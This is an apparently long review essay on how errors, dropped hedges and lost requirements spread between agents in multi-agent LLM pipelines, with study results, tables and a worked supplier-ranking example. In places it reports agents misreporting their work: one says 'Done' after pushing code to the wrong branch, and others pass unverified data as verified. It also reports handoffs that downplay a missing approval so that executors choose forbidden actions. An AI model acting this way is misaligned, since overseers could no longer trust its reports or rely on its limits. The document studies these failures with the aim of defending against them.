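Singh and Pawar tested two ways of finding the altered figures in each agent's output. One was a GPT-4o judge that did not have the filings, so it could only check whether a figure seemed plausible. The other was a program that compared numbers with the reference answers and evidence.

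| Output of | Model judge | Number matcher | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection drops most at the first handoff, where raw figures become calculations. The reviewer's step makes almost no difference. A stronger judge helps, but even Qwen3.5-397B caught only 87.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output. Models caught altered percentages much more easily than altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can be 15% higher without looking odd.

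Another experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a number matcher after the last agent, and one had the same matcher at every handoff. The handoff checks marked wrong figures and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| | No check | End check | Handoff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
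| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Consistency fell because, in 87 of 266 cases, agents deleted a marked figure without replacing it with the right one. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a smooth report built on a false figure can score higher than a correct report with a gap.

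### The four-state model

Singh and Pawar model an error as moving through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. At each handoff, the probability that the error escapes is one minus the share that the check flagged. The three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7%, so the chance of escaping all of them should be

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

or 10.6%. The measured survival rate was 16.2%, and the paper puts the difference down to rounding and reformatted numbers.

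A more basic problem is that the formula requires the chance that an error escapes the second check after escaping the first, but the 51.7% is a share of all 346 figures, including many that the first check had already flagged. The first check caught 75.4% of the figures and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later checks caught about five of the roughly 85 figures that got past the first. The remaining 23.1% passed every check, more than double the prediction. Some of those figures then dropped out of the text, which is how survival could be lower than 23.1%.

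The stage-by-stage counts, again as shares of all 346 figures, also change the picture of the last handoff.

| Output of | Present, no checks | Present, handoff checks | Flagged at handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | – |

The third check flagged 10.7% of the figures when only 24.6% were still in the text. If it flagged only figures that were there, it caught about 43% of them, against 78% and 74% for the first two checks. Errors become harder to catch in prose, but most of the 89.3% that escaped the third check were figures no longer in the text. Omitted figures may also explain most of the fall in scores in the first experiment, since a judge can't flag a figure that the writer has left out.

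Without checks, the number of altered figures fell along the chain. Any growth in errors would have to come from the new false statements that agents derive from those figures, which the study doesn't count.

Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first check over the others. This seems right, though the first check's advantage may be smaller than they suggest. The gap between the checked and unchecked pipelines was 22 points after the first check, 41 after the second and 44.5 at the end.

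### What the end check was allowed to do

The headline comparison, 58.4% against 16.2%, is not a fair test of early against late checking, because the end check could detect errors but not correct them. The final report was therefore the same as if nobody had checked, and the 2.3 points by which the end check beat no check at all can only be variation between runs. A fair test would send the report back for revision after the end check.

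The checks also used the reference answers. A real pipeline has to find the right passage in the source pages and decide whether the summary matches it. The 16.2% is therefore closer to a best case, at least for this kind of error. Matching numbers also won't catch a recall that the researcher agent left out, or a "should" that became "will".

The models are also old, and models differ widely in how well they recover from errors. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) examined tasks in which an agent made at least one error. In financial modelling, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of these tasks but finished only 9% of them correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50% and finished 45% correctly. A pipeline built on current models may lose fewer figures at each handoff, or make its mistakes in places that a number matcher doesn't check.

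### Sorting claims before they pass

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe a check that also works on ordinary sentences. It sits between the agents and handles each message in steps:

1. A model splits the message into single claims.
2. A small language model compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from the record are green and pass. Claims that contradict it are red, and the check returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. Claims that do neither are yellow.
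4. The fastest setting passes yellow claims on with a warning label. The balanced setting looks up evidence for those from influential agents, such as summarisers, and the strict setting does so for all of them.

If a claim is still marked red after several rewrites, the check removes it. Xie and colleagues tested the check on three multi-agent frameworks by planting a false claim, sometimes presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. They compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it.

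| | Final output free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per usable output | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The fast setting provides most of the benefit. The strict setting uses nearly three times as many tokens for another five points. An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, shows that the design depends on blocking a message and sending it back. Without that step, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The system still used tokens to find the errors, but finding them barely changed the outputs. Similarly, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, flagging a problem rarely led to a fix.

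The fast setting may do much less for a two-agent pipeline. When the researcher agent sends its first summary, there is no record of confirmed claims to contradict, so nearly every claim would be yellow and would pass with a label. The balanced setting should work better, because it looks up claims from summarisers like the researcher agent. It is hard to say how well the lookup would work on facts about pumps. In the experiment, it used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and the planted claims were deliberate falsehoods. A manufacturer's optimistic claim might well pass, since the manufacturer's own product page supports it.

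### Early or late

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite of Singh and Pawar's advice. The researchers introduced faults at different steps of more than 100 workflows and measured the damage to the final answer. Faults at the last step did the most harm, followed by faults at the first. Later agents often corrected faults in between. The researchers therefore recommend prioritizing checks on the last step, then the first, then steps that combine many inputs.

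The two results are compatible because Ro and colleagues ask where a new fault does the most damage, while Singh and Pawar ask where to catch a fault that entered at the start. A two-agent pipeline has only a first step and a last step, and the last step also combines many inputs, since it puts every score together.

Coding agents provide some evidence that a late check can be worthwhile if it can still change the work. In a preliminary test in *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), an agent generated alternative actions and picked the best one. Doing this at every step solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the usual cost. Doing it only when the agent was closing out a task, about 4% of steps, solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the usual cost. The agent solved about 75.5% without any checks, so the saving from checking only at the end is much clearer than the improvement in tasks solved.

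Checking after a provisional ranking also lets the checker focus on the claims that decide the order. Before anyone has scored the suppliers, it can't tell which two of the 20 claims those are, so it has to check all 20 or guess. Once it can see that A leads B by 0.1 points, it can go straight to A's reliability claim. But a late checker needs access to the sources, and it will miss a supplier whose best evidence never reached the summary.

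### An experiment that would settle it

The deciding test would use ranking tasks with a known right order, such as past purchases whose failure records are now available. Current models would make their own mistakes instead of receiving planted ones. Each task would run four times: with no check, with a check of the summary before ranking, with a check after a provisional ranking, and with both. Every checker would see the sources but no reference answers, and could send the work back. All four versions would have the same total budget, so the unchecked version could do more research instead. The main measure would be how often the wrong option comes first. The test would also count how many rankings each check corrected and how many it made wrong.

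The test would also have to separate inherited errors from new ones. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in a row, did this by rerunning the agent on each later bug from a perfect starting state. Of 663 failures on the second and third bugs, 318 (48%) disappeared, so earlier mistakes had caused them. The share rose from 43% on the second bug to 52% on the third. The equivalent in a ranking pipeline is to rerun the ranking agent with a corrected summary. If the wrong order disappears, a check at the handoff could have prevented it. If it remains, the fault lies in the ranking step, and only a later check could catch it.

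Some wrong rankings will also disappear by chance when a pipeline is rerun. When Huang and colleagues replayed failed runs without repairing anything, 42.1% of the replays in one mathematics set-up succeeded. In four of seven set-ups, repairing an error raised the success rate 23 to 46 percentage points above that of unrepaired replays. Repair made no clear difference in the two set-ups that involved web browsing or deep research, which are the closest to a researcher agent's work.

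The experiment would need about 900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a check that cuts wrong first choices from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes each version runs on different tasks. Running every version on the same tasks would reduce the number, by an amount that depends on how often the versions fail on the same tasks.

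## Whether the ranking agent notices the researcher's mistakes

If nothing checks the summary at the handoff, only the ranking agent can catch a false claim before it affects the ranking. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, published in September 2026, tests how often models catch such claims by altering what their tools return and counting how often the errors reach the final answer. The fourteen models tested used a web search, a subagent that reads documents, or a program that runs code. The subagent tests come closest to a two-agent pipeline, because the model received only the subagent's summary of the documents.

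### Adoption and override rates

In the main subagent test, a model had to summarise three named documents and could send a subagent to read each one. The subagent returned five sentences, one of which made a false headline claim. In the altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, for example, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) relied on convolution instead of attention.

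The adoption rate is the share of cases with false content in which the model repeats that content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, but it counts only the items that the model gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. If a ranking agent receives 100 false claims and repeats 40 of them, its adoption rate is 40%. If it knew the right answer without the tool in 30 of the 100 cases and repeated the false claim in 8 of those 30, its override rate is 27%.

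The measured averages were close to these invented numbers. The false claim reached the final answer in 40.1% of cases (adoption), and in 26.8% of cases where the model had been right unaided (override). Adoption ranged from 22.5% for the larger of two Gemma 4 models to 61.4% for the smaller. With web search, adoption averaged 68.0% and override averaged 56.4%.

In many pipelines, code pastes the summary into the ranking agent's context, so the model never calls a subagent. This seems to make little difference to adoption, which for six of the models was 39.0% when the summary came from a subagent call, 36.7% when the user supplied it and 37.4% when it appeared under a "Context" heading.

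### Why adoption was 40% in one test and 95% in another

Another test used 60 multiple-choice questions, each about a different long document. Seven models could request a report of eight to ten sentences from a subagent that had the document. When the researchers changed the one sentence that decided the answer, the models chose the false option 94.7% of the time.

The gap comes partly from the task and partly from what the models already knew. A model writing a summary can leave out a claim or word it vaguely, so even true claims often disappear, whereas a multiple-choice question forces the model to choose an answer. The table separates the two effects by comparing how often true and false claims survived. Its first three rows are averages for six models.

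| Material | True claim survived | False claim survived | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known papers | 77.2% | 25.8% | 0.33 |
| Nineteenth-century novels | 60.0% | 33.0% | 0.55 |
| Papers newer than the models | 67.2% | 58.2% | 0.87 |
| Questions on long documents | 99.2% | 94.7% | 0.95 |

For papers the models could not have seen, adjusting the ratio for claims that disappear anyway closes most of the gap. False claims about those papers survived nearly as often as true ones. A ranking agent is also unlikely to know Supplier A's current delivery times, so the last two rows are the better guide to the pump example.

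The override rate on the long-document questions was 91.9%, which looks worse because it counts only questions that the models had answered correctly unaided. But with four options per question, a model guessing at random gets at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time. Unaided accuracy was only 40.3%, so many of the correct unaided answers were probably guesses, and it is sensible to give up a guess in favour of a report from an agent that has read the document.

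Models sometimes abandon a correct answer even when they weren't guessing. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

In a third test, which is closer to filling in a scorecard, six models had to get a literary fact from a subagent, convert it to a number using a table and then do a calculation with the code tool. They solved 98.8% of the problems when the subagent and the code tool were both correct, and 26.2% when both were wrong. They adopted the subagent's false fact in 49.1% of cases.

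### Whether stronger models notice more

The study tested four frontier models (two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, plus Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.4), but it gave them only 90 questions and only web search, not a subagent's summary. When they received the false answer, they adopted it 49% to 59% of the time, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. These results are better than the 14-model averages, but the samples are small (the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%), and newer models have since surpassed these four.

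Within a model family, larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), however, Wang and Vemuri let agents consult a graph neural network, a model trained on data about linked items, and found that agents with stronger language models adopted its output more completely.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks, and reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than versions of the same models without extended reasoning. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates how well they detect bad values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault.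 A false claim in a summary resembles the plausible wrong value, since it comes with no error message.

### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Models sometimes question a false result and pass it on anyway. The overreliance study examined the reasoning of six models in runs where they adopted the false content, although only for web search and the code tool. Two Qwen models expose their full reasoning:

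| Model and tool | Questioned the result | Mentioned the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, code | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 96.0% | 64.2% |

Almost none of this reached the user. Qwen3-30B never warned the user in its 355 code runs, and Qwen3-235B did so in 12 of its 173 runs. Across all 14 models and both tools, 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning. Muse Glimmer wrote two thirds of those warnings, and the share was 1.5% when that model was excluded.

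The code results may exaggerate the problem. The instructions told models to use the tool, so some may have reported its output simply to comply. When the user supplied the same wrong numbers directly, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The "questioned" column also includes remarks about rounding and formatting. Even so, the traces show that a model can notice an error and still give a wrong final answer. A ranking agent might doubt A's reliability and still return an 8 with no caveat, especially if the scorecard accepts only numbers.

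### What instructions and labels achieve

The researchers added one of three instructions to the prompt. "Compare" told the model to compare the subagent's report with what it already knew. "Verify" told it to request a different kind of follow-up check if the report conflicted with its knowledge or the task. "Disclose" told it to tell the user about conflicting evidence. The table gives averages for six models in the subagent test.

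| Instruction | True claim survived | False claim adopted | False claim adopted, papers newer than the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| Compare | 63.7% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Verify | 69.9% | 35.2% | 58.3% |
| Disclose | 66.4% | 38.0% | 55.4% |

Compare blocked the most false claims, but it also blocked some true ones. The trade-off was sharpest for novels, where adoption of false claims fell from 33.0% to 11.4% and survival of true claims fell from 60.0% to 49.5%.

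The study recommends Verify as the best balance, because it lowered adoption with all three tools and did almost no harm when the tools were correct. Adoption fell from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code tool and from 75.4% to 70.0% with search. The case for using Verify on summaries is weaker, because two of the six models account for nearly all of the improvement in the subagent test, and adoption rose by 6.8 points for Qwen3-30B. Verify made no difference for papers newer than the models.

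The wording of the instruction partly explains this. It calls for a check only when the report conflicts with something, and a model with no prior information about a paper will rarely detect a conflict. The test also limited what a check could achieve, because the subagent returned the same stored text every time, whereas a real researcher agent could reopen the page. A ranking agent would probably do better if told to check every claim that decides the order, even if the claim doesn't look suspicious.

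Reliability labels were tested only on web search. Marking the altered results "low" reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while marking them "high" left it at 74.9%. Labels had no significant effect unless the prompt included an instruction to consider them. Only altered results carried labels, so the harm from marking a correct result "low" is unknown. In LaunderBench, labels that described a claim's weak origin worked far better, but the answering models could not see the pages.

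Retraining models on search tasks also achieved little. Only one of the four main training methods reduced adoption in all three retrained models, and by less than five points in each.

### Contradicting evidence that agents left unused

An agent can have evidence that contradicts an error and still not use it. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced in their November 2026 study, 68 contained evidence against the error, and agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent, for example, remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then passed the gyms as verified.

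Agents rarely caught each other's errors. The agent at fault or its manager flagged a problem in 17 runs, a tool or dedicated verifier in 9, and another agent in only 3. A ranking agent without instructions to check the summary is in much the same position as those other agents.

The study estimates that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the runs, but nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer to test this. A language model labelled the runs. In 59% of the 88 runs that people had also labelled, it placed the start of the error within one step of the one they had marked as decisive, but the study reports no human check of the model's labels for unused evidence. Every run in the sample failed, so the figure of 7 out of 68 probably understates how often agents act on contradictions in general.

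### When it is reasonable to trust the summary

A ranking agent that sees only the summary can catch some errors, such as a total that doesn't add up or two sentences that contradict each other. It can't tell that option A's delivery time is actually six weeks if the summary says four weeks and that is plausible.

Making the ranking agent more suspicious isn't enough to catch the researcher's mistakes, because most of the claims it flags may be true. Suppose the researcher agent gets 95 of 100 claims right, and the ranking agent, judging only by plausibility, flags 30% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. On average, it flags 1.5 false claims and 4.75 true ones, so about three quarters of the claims it flags are true. Without the sources, it can't correct the claims it rejects. With them, it can correct the 1.5 false claims and keep the 4.75 true ones, but it will still miss the other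 3.5 false claims unless it also checks claims that look plausible.

Experiments also show that an agent that rejects bad evidence still needs good evidence to replace it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required facts from several pages. The model scored 44.8 with correct search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. A filter that rejected nearly all the misleading results gave only limited gains, because the model then had to rely on its own knowledge. When only the first result was misleading and later searches worked normally, the score was 39.1. The models tested were mostly small and are now old, but the same problem should affect any agent that knows little about the subject.

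*DRNOISE* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between suspicion and access. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Certificate and delivery records point to one supplier, and a false trade review names another. GPT-5.4 worked on the tasks under several conditions.

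| What GPT-5.4 received | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search tool, no false document | 81 |
| Search tool, false document added | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify | 28 |
| The same, with instructions to check overviews against records | 64 to 67 |
| All the records directly, plus the false document | 91 |

A general warning helped much less than having the records in the model's context. The model that scored 12 could also have searched for the records, and it found at least one truthful record in every task, but it usually stopped too soon, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. So a ranking agent may need the relevant passages, or a firm instruction to open them, rather than just a search tool or a list of links. The score of 91 is probably optimistic for ordinary web research, because the records had already been selected to answer each question.

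*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments that disrupted messages between agents. Switching to a design that gave agents another route to the evidence rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. When a message arrived with content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of a problem.

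Signs of careful work are a poor substitute for evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, sent its code to the wrong branch of the project and reported "Done". The tests didn't check where the code was sent. Similarly, a pump summary with twenty correct citations can be wrong about the one claim that puts A first.

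Supplying the passages doesn't have to make the ranking agent's input much longer. A leads B by 0.1 points, and that lead depends on A's reliability score, so the first passage to include is the manufacturer's sentence saying that A should run for five years without major repairs. The ranking agent would then at least have the word "should" in its context when it chose a score.

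## How lost caveats make a ranking overconfident

A score of 8 doesn't show whether the evidence behind it was hedged. If the summary drops "should" from the manufacturer's claim that A "should run for five years", A scores 8 and ranks first. The summary is the only step that claims more than its source supports, and its claim may still turn out to be true. But the buyer gets a firm recommendation based on a hedged estimate.

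March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) describes the same problem in human organisations and calls it "uncertainty absorption". People draw inferences from evidence and pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. A summary should absorb some uncertainty, since a ranking agent that had to weigh every doubt again might as well read the sources. But a doubt can also disappear without anyone deciding that it doesn't matter.

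### How often models drop a hedge

Medical notes are a good place to measure the loss of caveats, because "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead to immediate treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) built a benchmark from 1,200 hospital documents. Rule-based software searched them for known phrases, such as "cannot exclude", and linked each phrase to the finding it qualified. This produced 9,184 pairs of phrases and findings on a five-level scale: certainly absent, probably present, possibly present, undetermined, and something to check for.

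Three models from 2025 then wrote a short summary of each document for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Without special instructions, they kept the original degree of uncertainty for 34% to 46% of the findings they mentioned. They turned 38% to 45% into definite statements and made only 1% to 2% more doubtful. Such one-sided errors are a particular problem for a ranking because removing every hedge helps the supplier whose claims were weakest.

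A "guarded" prompt required the models to use only the source, add nothing and avoid making hedged statements definite. The table gives results for the clinician summaries, which are closest to a researcher agent's work.

| Model and prompt | Findings mentioned | Of these, same uncertainty | Of these, made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 55.3% | 43.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, guarded | 67.8% | 62.5% | 24.6% |
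| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, guarded | 62.5% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain | 53.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, guarded | 59.2% | 56.2% | 29.3% |

With the plain prompt, 23% to 24% of all findings reached the summary at their original strength (the first two columns multiplied together), compared with 33% to 42% with the guarded prompt. The guarded prompt helped less with the plain-language versions, where the models still made 34% to 40% of the findings definite.

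These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the pairs and judged 82% of the sample correct. More than a third of the pairs are firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", rather than hedges. An unusually reworded hedge may also count as lost, which would inflate the share made definite.

The models could often recognise hedges that they failed to keep. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the right level of certainty to 78% of 500 examples. Similarly, GPT-4o recognised weak claims in LaunderBench but left that judgment out of its prose. Gemini was worse at comparing several hedges, a task similar to a ranking agent's when it weighs hedged claims about five suppliers. It put two findings in the right order of certainty 86% of the time, but got the whole order right for only 48% of groups of five.

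A routine quality check would probably miss the lost hedges. BERTScore, a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, was between 82% and 87% for every model and prompt.

### When a requirement becomes a caveat

Some facts should remove an option instead of lowering its score. Suppose the buyer requires a valid safety certificate and A's has expired. If the ranking agent can tell from the summary that this rules A out, it puts B first. If it reads only that A's certificate "is due for renewal", it may treat this as a small drawback and cut A's reliability score from 8 to 7.9. A's total is then 7.15, still above B's 7.1.

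*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loss on invented office tasks. In one, a company wants to send a document to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer with the full record identifies the problem, a model writes a handoff, and an executor chooses an action without seeing the full policy. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 runs of the main test, so any loss happened after the review.

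| How the handoff treats the requirement | Weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compresses it but keeps the record's structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fits it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compresses it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Handoffs often mentioned the subject of a caveat but left out what it required. One handoff described the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. A search for the word "approval" would have missed this problem because the word was still there.

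These rates don't show how often ordinary pipelines lose requirements. The researchers chose handoffs that put requirements under pressure, and told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat caveats as a reason to stop. In a separate test, a light, one-step summary weakened the requirement in 25% of runs but led to no forbidden actions. Models also differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in the main test, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning chose one in 58.3% of its runs.

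In the repair experiments, the executor received 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full description of the requirement (the stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile) cut this to zero. In a related test, a stop label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, but stating the missing condition alone cut them only to 73.4%. Writing "A's certificate has expired" may therefore prevent far fewer errors than writing "A is not eligible until it renews its certificate".

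Telling the executor to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but it didn't repair the handoff for any other agent that used it. In a ranking pipeline, ordinary code can apply the requirement before scoring. A weighted total is unsuitable for this because high scores on other criteria can offset a failure.

### Treating the best guess as certain

Even if a summary says that A's reliability is probably 8, the ranking agent can drop the "probably". Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in people's multistage inference, where one uncertain conclusion serves as evidence for another. Schum (1973), introducing a journal issue on the subject, described events as links in a chain from what people observe to the hypothesis they care about. The same issue contains *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973). The hypothesis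 is that people take the most likely conclusion from the first stage and treat it as certain.

Suppose a trade magazine reports that A's pumps passed an endurance test, and there is a 70% chance that they really did. If they passed, the probability that A is more reliable than B is 80%. If they didn't, it is 20%. The right answer combines both cases:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Someone who treats the pass as certain gets 80%. The calculation is harder with several reports that may conflict. *A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) derives formulas for how much weight such reports deserve when no source is fully reliable.

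The best-guess mistake is easy to make in a scorecard, because each score has only one cell and the most likely value is the obvious entry.

### The supplier ranking with its doubts restored

Suppose the evidence gives A a reliability of 8 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 7. B's reliability is 7 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 6, independently of A's. All the other scores are certain, so C's total stays at 6.8. There are four possible cases:

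| A's reliability | B's reliability | Probability | A's total | B's total | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0.48 | 7.2 | 7.1 | A |
| 8 | 6 | 0.12 | 7.2 | 6.6 | A |
| 7 | 7 | 0.32 | 6.7 | 7.1 | B |
| 7 | 6 | 0.08 | 6.7 | 6.6 | C |

The original scorecard used only the top row, which is the likeliest case but more likely wrong than right. Across all four cases, A comes first with probability 0.60, B with 0.32 and C with 0.08. The expected totals of A and B are the same:

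A: 0.6 × 7.2 + 0.4 × 6.7 = 7.0

B: 0.8 × 7.1 + 0.2 × 6.6 = 7.0

So A's lead of 0.1 points came entirely from filling each cell with its most likely value. A is still the best choice for a buyer who wants the highest chance of picking the top supplier. But A comes last in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for B, so a buyer who mainly wants to avoid the worst supplier should prefer B.

Ranking by expected score and ranking by the chance of coming first can give different results. If the probability that A's reliability is 8 were 0.5, A would still be the most likely to come first (50% to B's 40%), but its expected total would be 6.95, below B's 7.0. A pipeline therefore has to state which method it uses.

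The probabilities also help a buyer decide what to check. Finding out A's true reliability before choosing would raise the expected total of the chosen supplier from 7.0 to 7.12, while finding out B's would raise it only to 7.08. A buyer with time for only one phone call about failure records would therefore gain more by asking about A.

### Sampling when there are many uncertain claims

Twenty claims that may each be true or false have more than a million combinations. Code can sample them instead of listing them:

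1. Draw a value for each uncertain claim according to its probability.
2. Remove any option that fails a requirement in this draw.
3. Turn the values into scores, calculate the totals and record the order.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often each option takes each place.

If an option comes first in a share p of N draws, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 1,000 draws, the standard error of A's 0.60 share is about 1.5 percentage points. The draws take almost no compute if a fixed table turns claims into scores. Without such a table, the ranking agent can score each possible value once, and code can run the draws using those scores.

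Claims that share an origin must be drawn jointly. Suppose the same laboratory tested A and B, and tends to overrate both when it overrates one. In the extreme case, A's reliability is 7 whenever B's is 6, while the separate probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.8. A still comes first 60% of the time, but B and C now each come first 20% of the time. C's chance has more than doubled, although each claim is as certain as before.

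Running the ranking agent many times on one summary measures how much the model's output varies, including any effect of the order in which it reads the options. It doesn't measure the uncertainty in the research behind the summary. If the summary states option A's reliability as plain fact, a thousand runs may all rank A first, but their agreement is no evidence that the pumps will last.

The method needs numbers, and words don't convey them reliably. According to Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, some readers take "likely" to mean a 60% chance and others a 30% chance. If A's reliability is "likely" to be 8, A ranks first with probability 0.60 under the first reading. Under the second, that probability drops to 0.30, and B ranks first with probability 0.56. Full Fact also warns that people who see "likely" in several sources may conclude "very likely", which is an easy mistake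 when three pages repeat one manufacturer's claim.

### Testing the probabilities

Probabilities are calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. To test a ranking pipeline, a team can run it on past decisions where the best option is now known, and compare the stated chances of being best with how often those options were best. This takes many decisions, because even if 100 options each have a true 60% chance, luck alone will usually put the observed share between 50% and 70%.

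Calibration isn't enough by itself. A pipeline that gives each of three suppliers a one-third chance every time is perfectly calibrated and completely useless. The Brier score, which also served to price a handoff, penalises vague forecasts as well as overconfident ones. For a ranking it is

Σ (p − y)²

where p is an option's stated chance of being best, y is 1 for the option that was best and 0 for the others, and lower is better. If the supplier probabilities are right, stating them scores 0.53 on average. Giving every supplier one third scores 0.67, and giving A 100% scores 0.80. By this measure, a firm first place for A is worse than admitting to no knowledge at all.

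Rankings are hard to check because buyers usually learn only how their chosen supplier performed, though failure records from other customers can fill some of the gap. Individual claims are easier to check because each ranking contains many of them, and the team can count how many of those given a 60% chance turned out to be true. But both versions of the laboratory example would pass that test, even though C's chance of coming first is 8% in one and 20% in the other.

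### What an agent's stated confidence is worth

Agents that work in several steps tend to be far too confident, so the probabilities a researcher agent gives for its own claims may be too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance of success on 100 coding tasks after the work was done. The average estimate was 73% for a GPT model that succeeded 35% of the time, 77% for a Gemini model that succeeded 22% of the time, and 61% for a Claude model that succeeded 27% of the time.

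Models are also overconfident when they do web research. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of long searches. Halfway through, their stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the searches succeeded. By the end it had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate.

The agent's final confidence was still good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the right answer had the higher confidence about 85% of the time, compared with at most 60% for confidence stated halfway through the search. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of searches dropped at least one line of enquiry, so early confidence often applied to a line the agent later abandoned. A researcher agent should therefore state its confidence after it finishes searching.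 When the researchers flagged every search with a final confidence below 90%, they caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged searches had failed.

An overconfident agent's stated confidence levels can still show which claims to check first, but they can't be used directly in the sampling procedure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and recommends recalibration. In the simplest form of recalibration, code replaces 0.65 with 0.31 if past claims with a stated confidence of 65% were right 31% of the time.

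The correction has to be learned from similar tasks. The 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction learned from delivery dates, which are easy to look up, could therefore leave an agent much too confident about reliability. The agent's tools also matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search increased agents' overconfidence, while running code reduced it.

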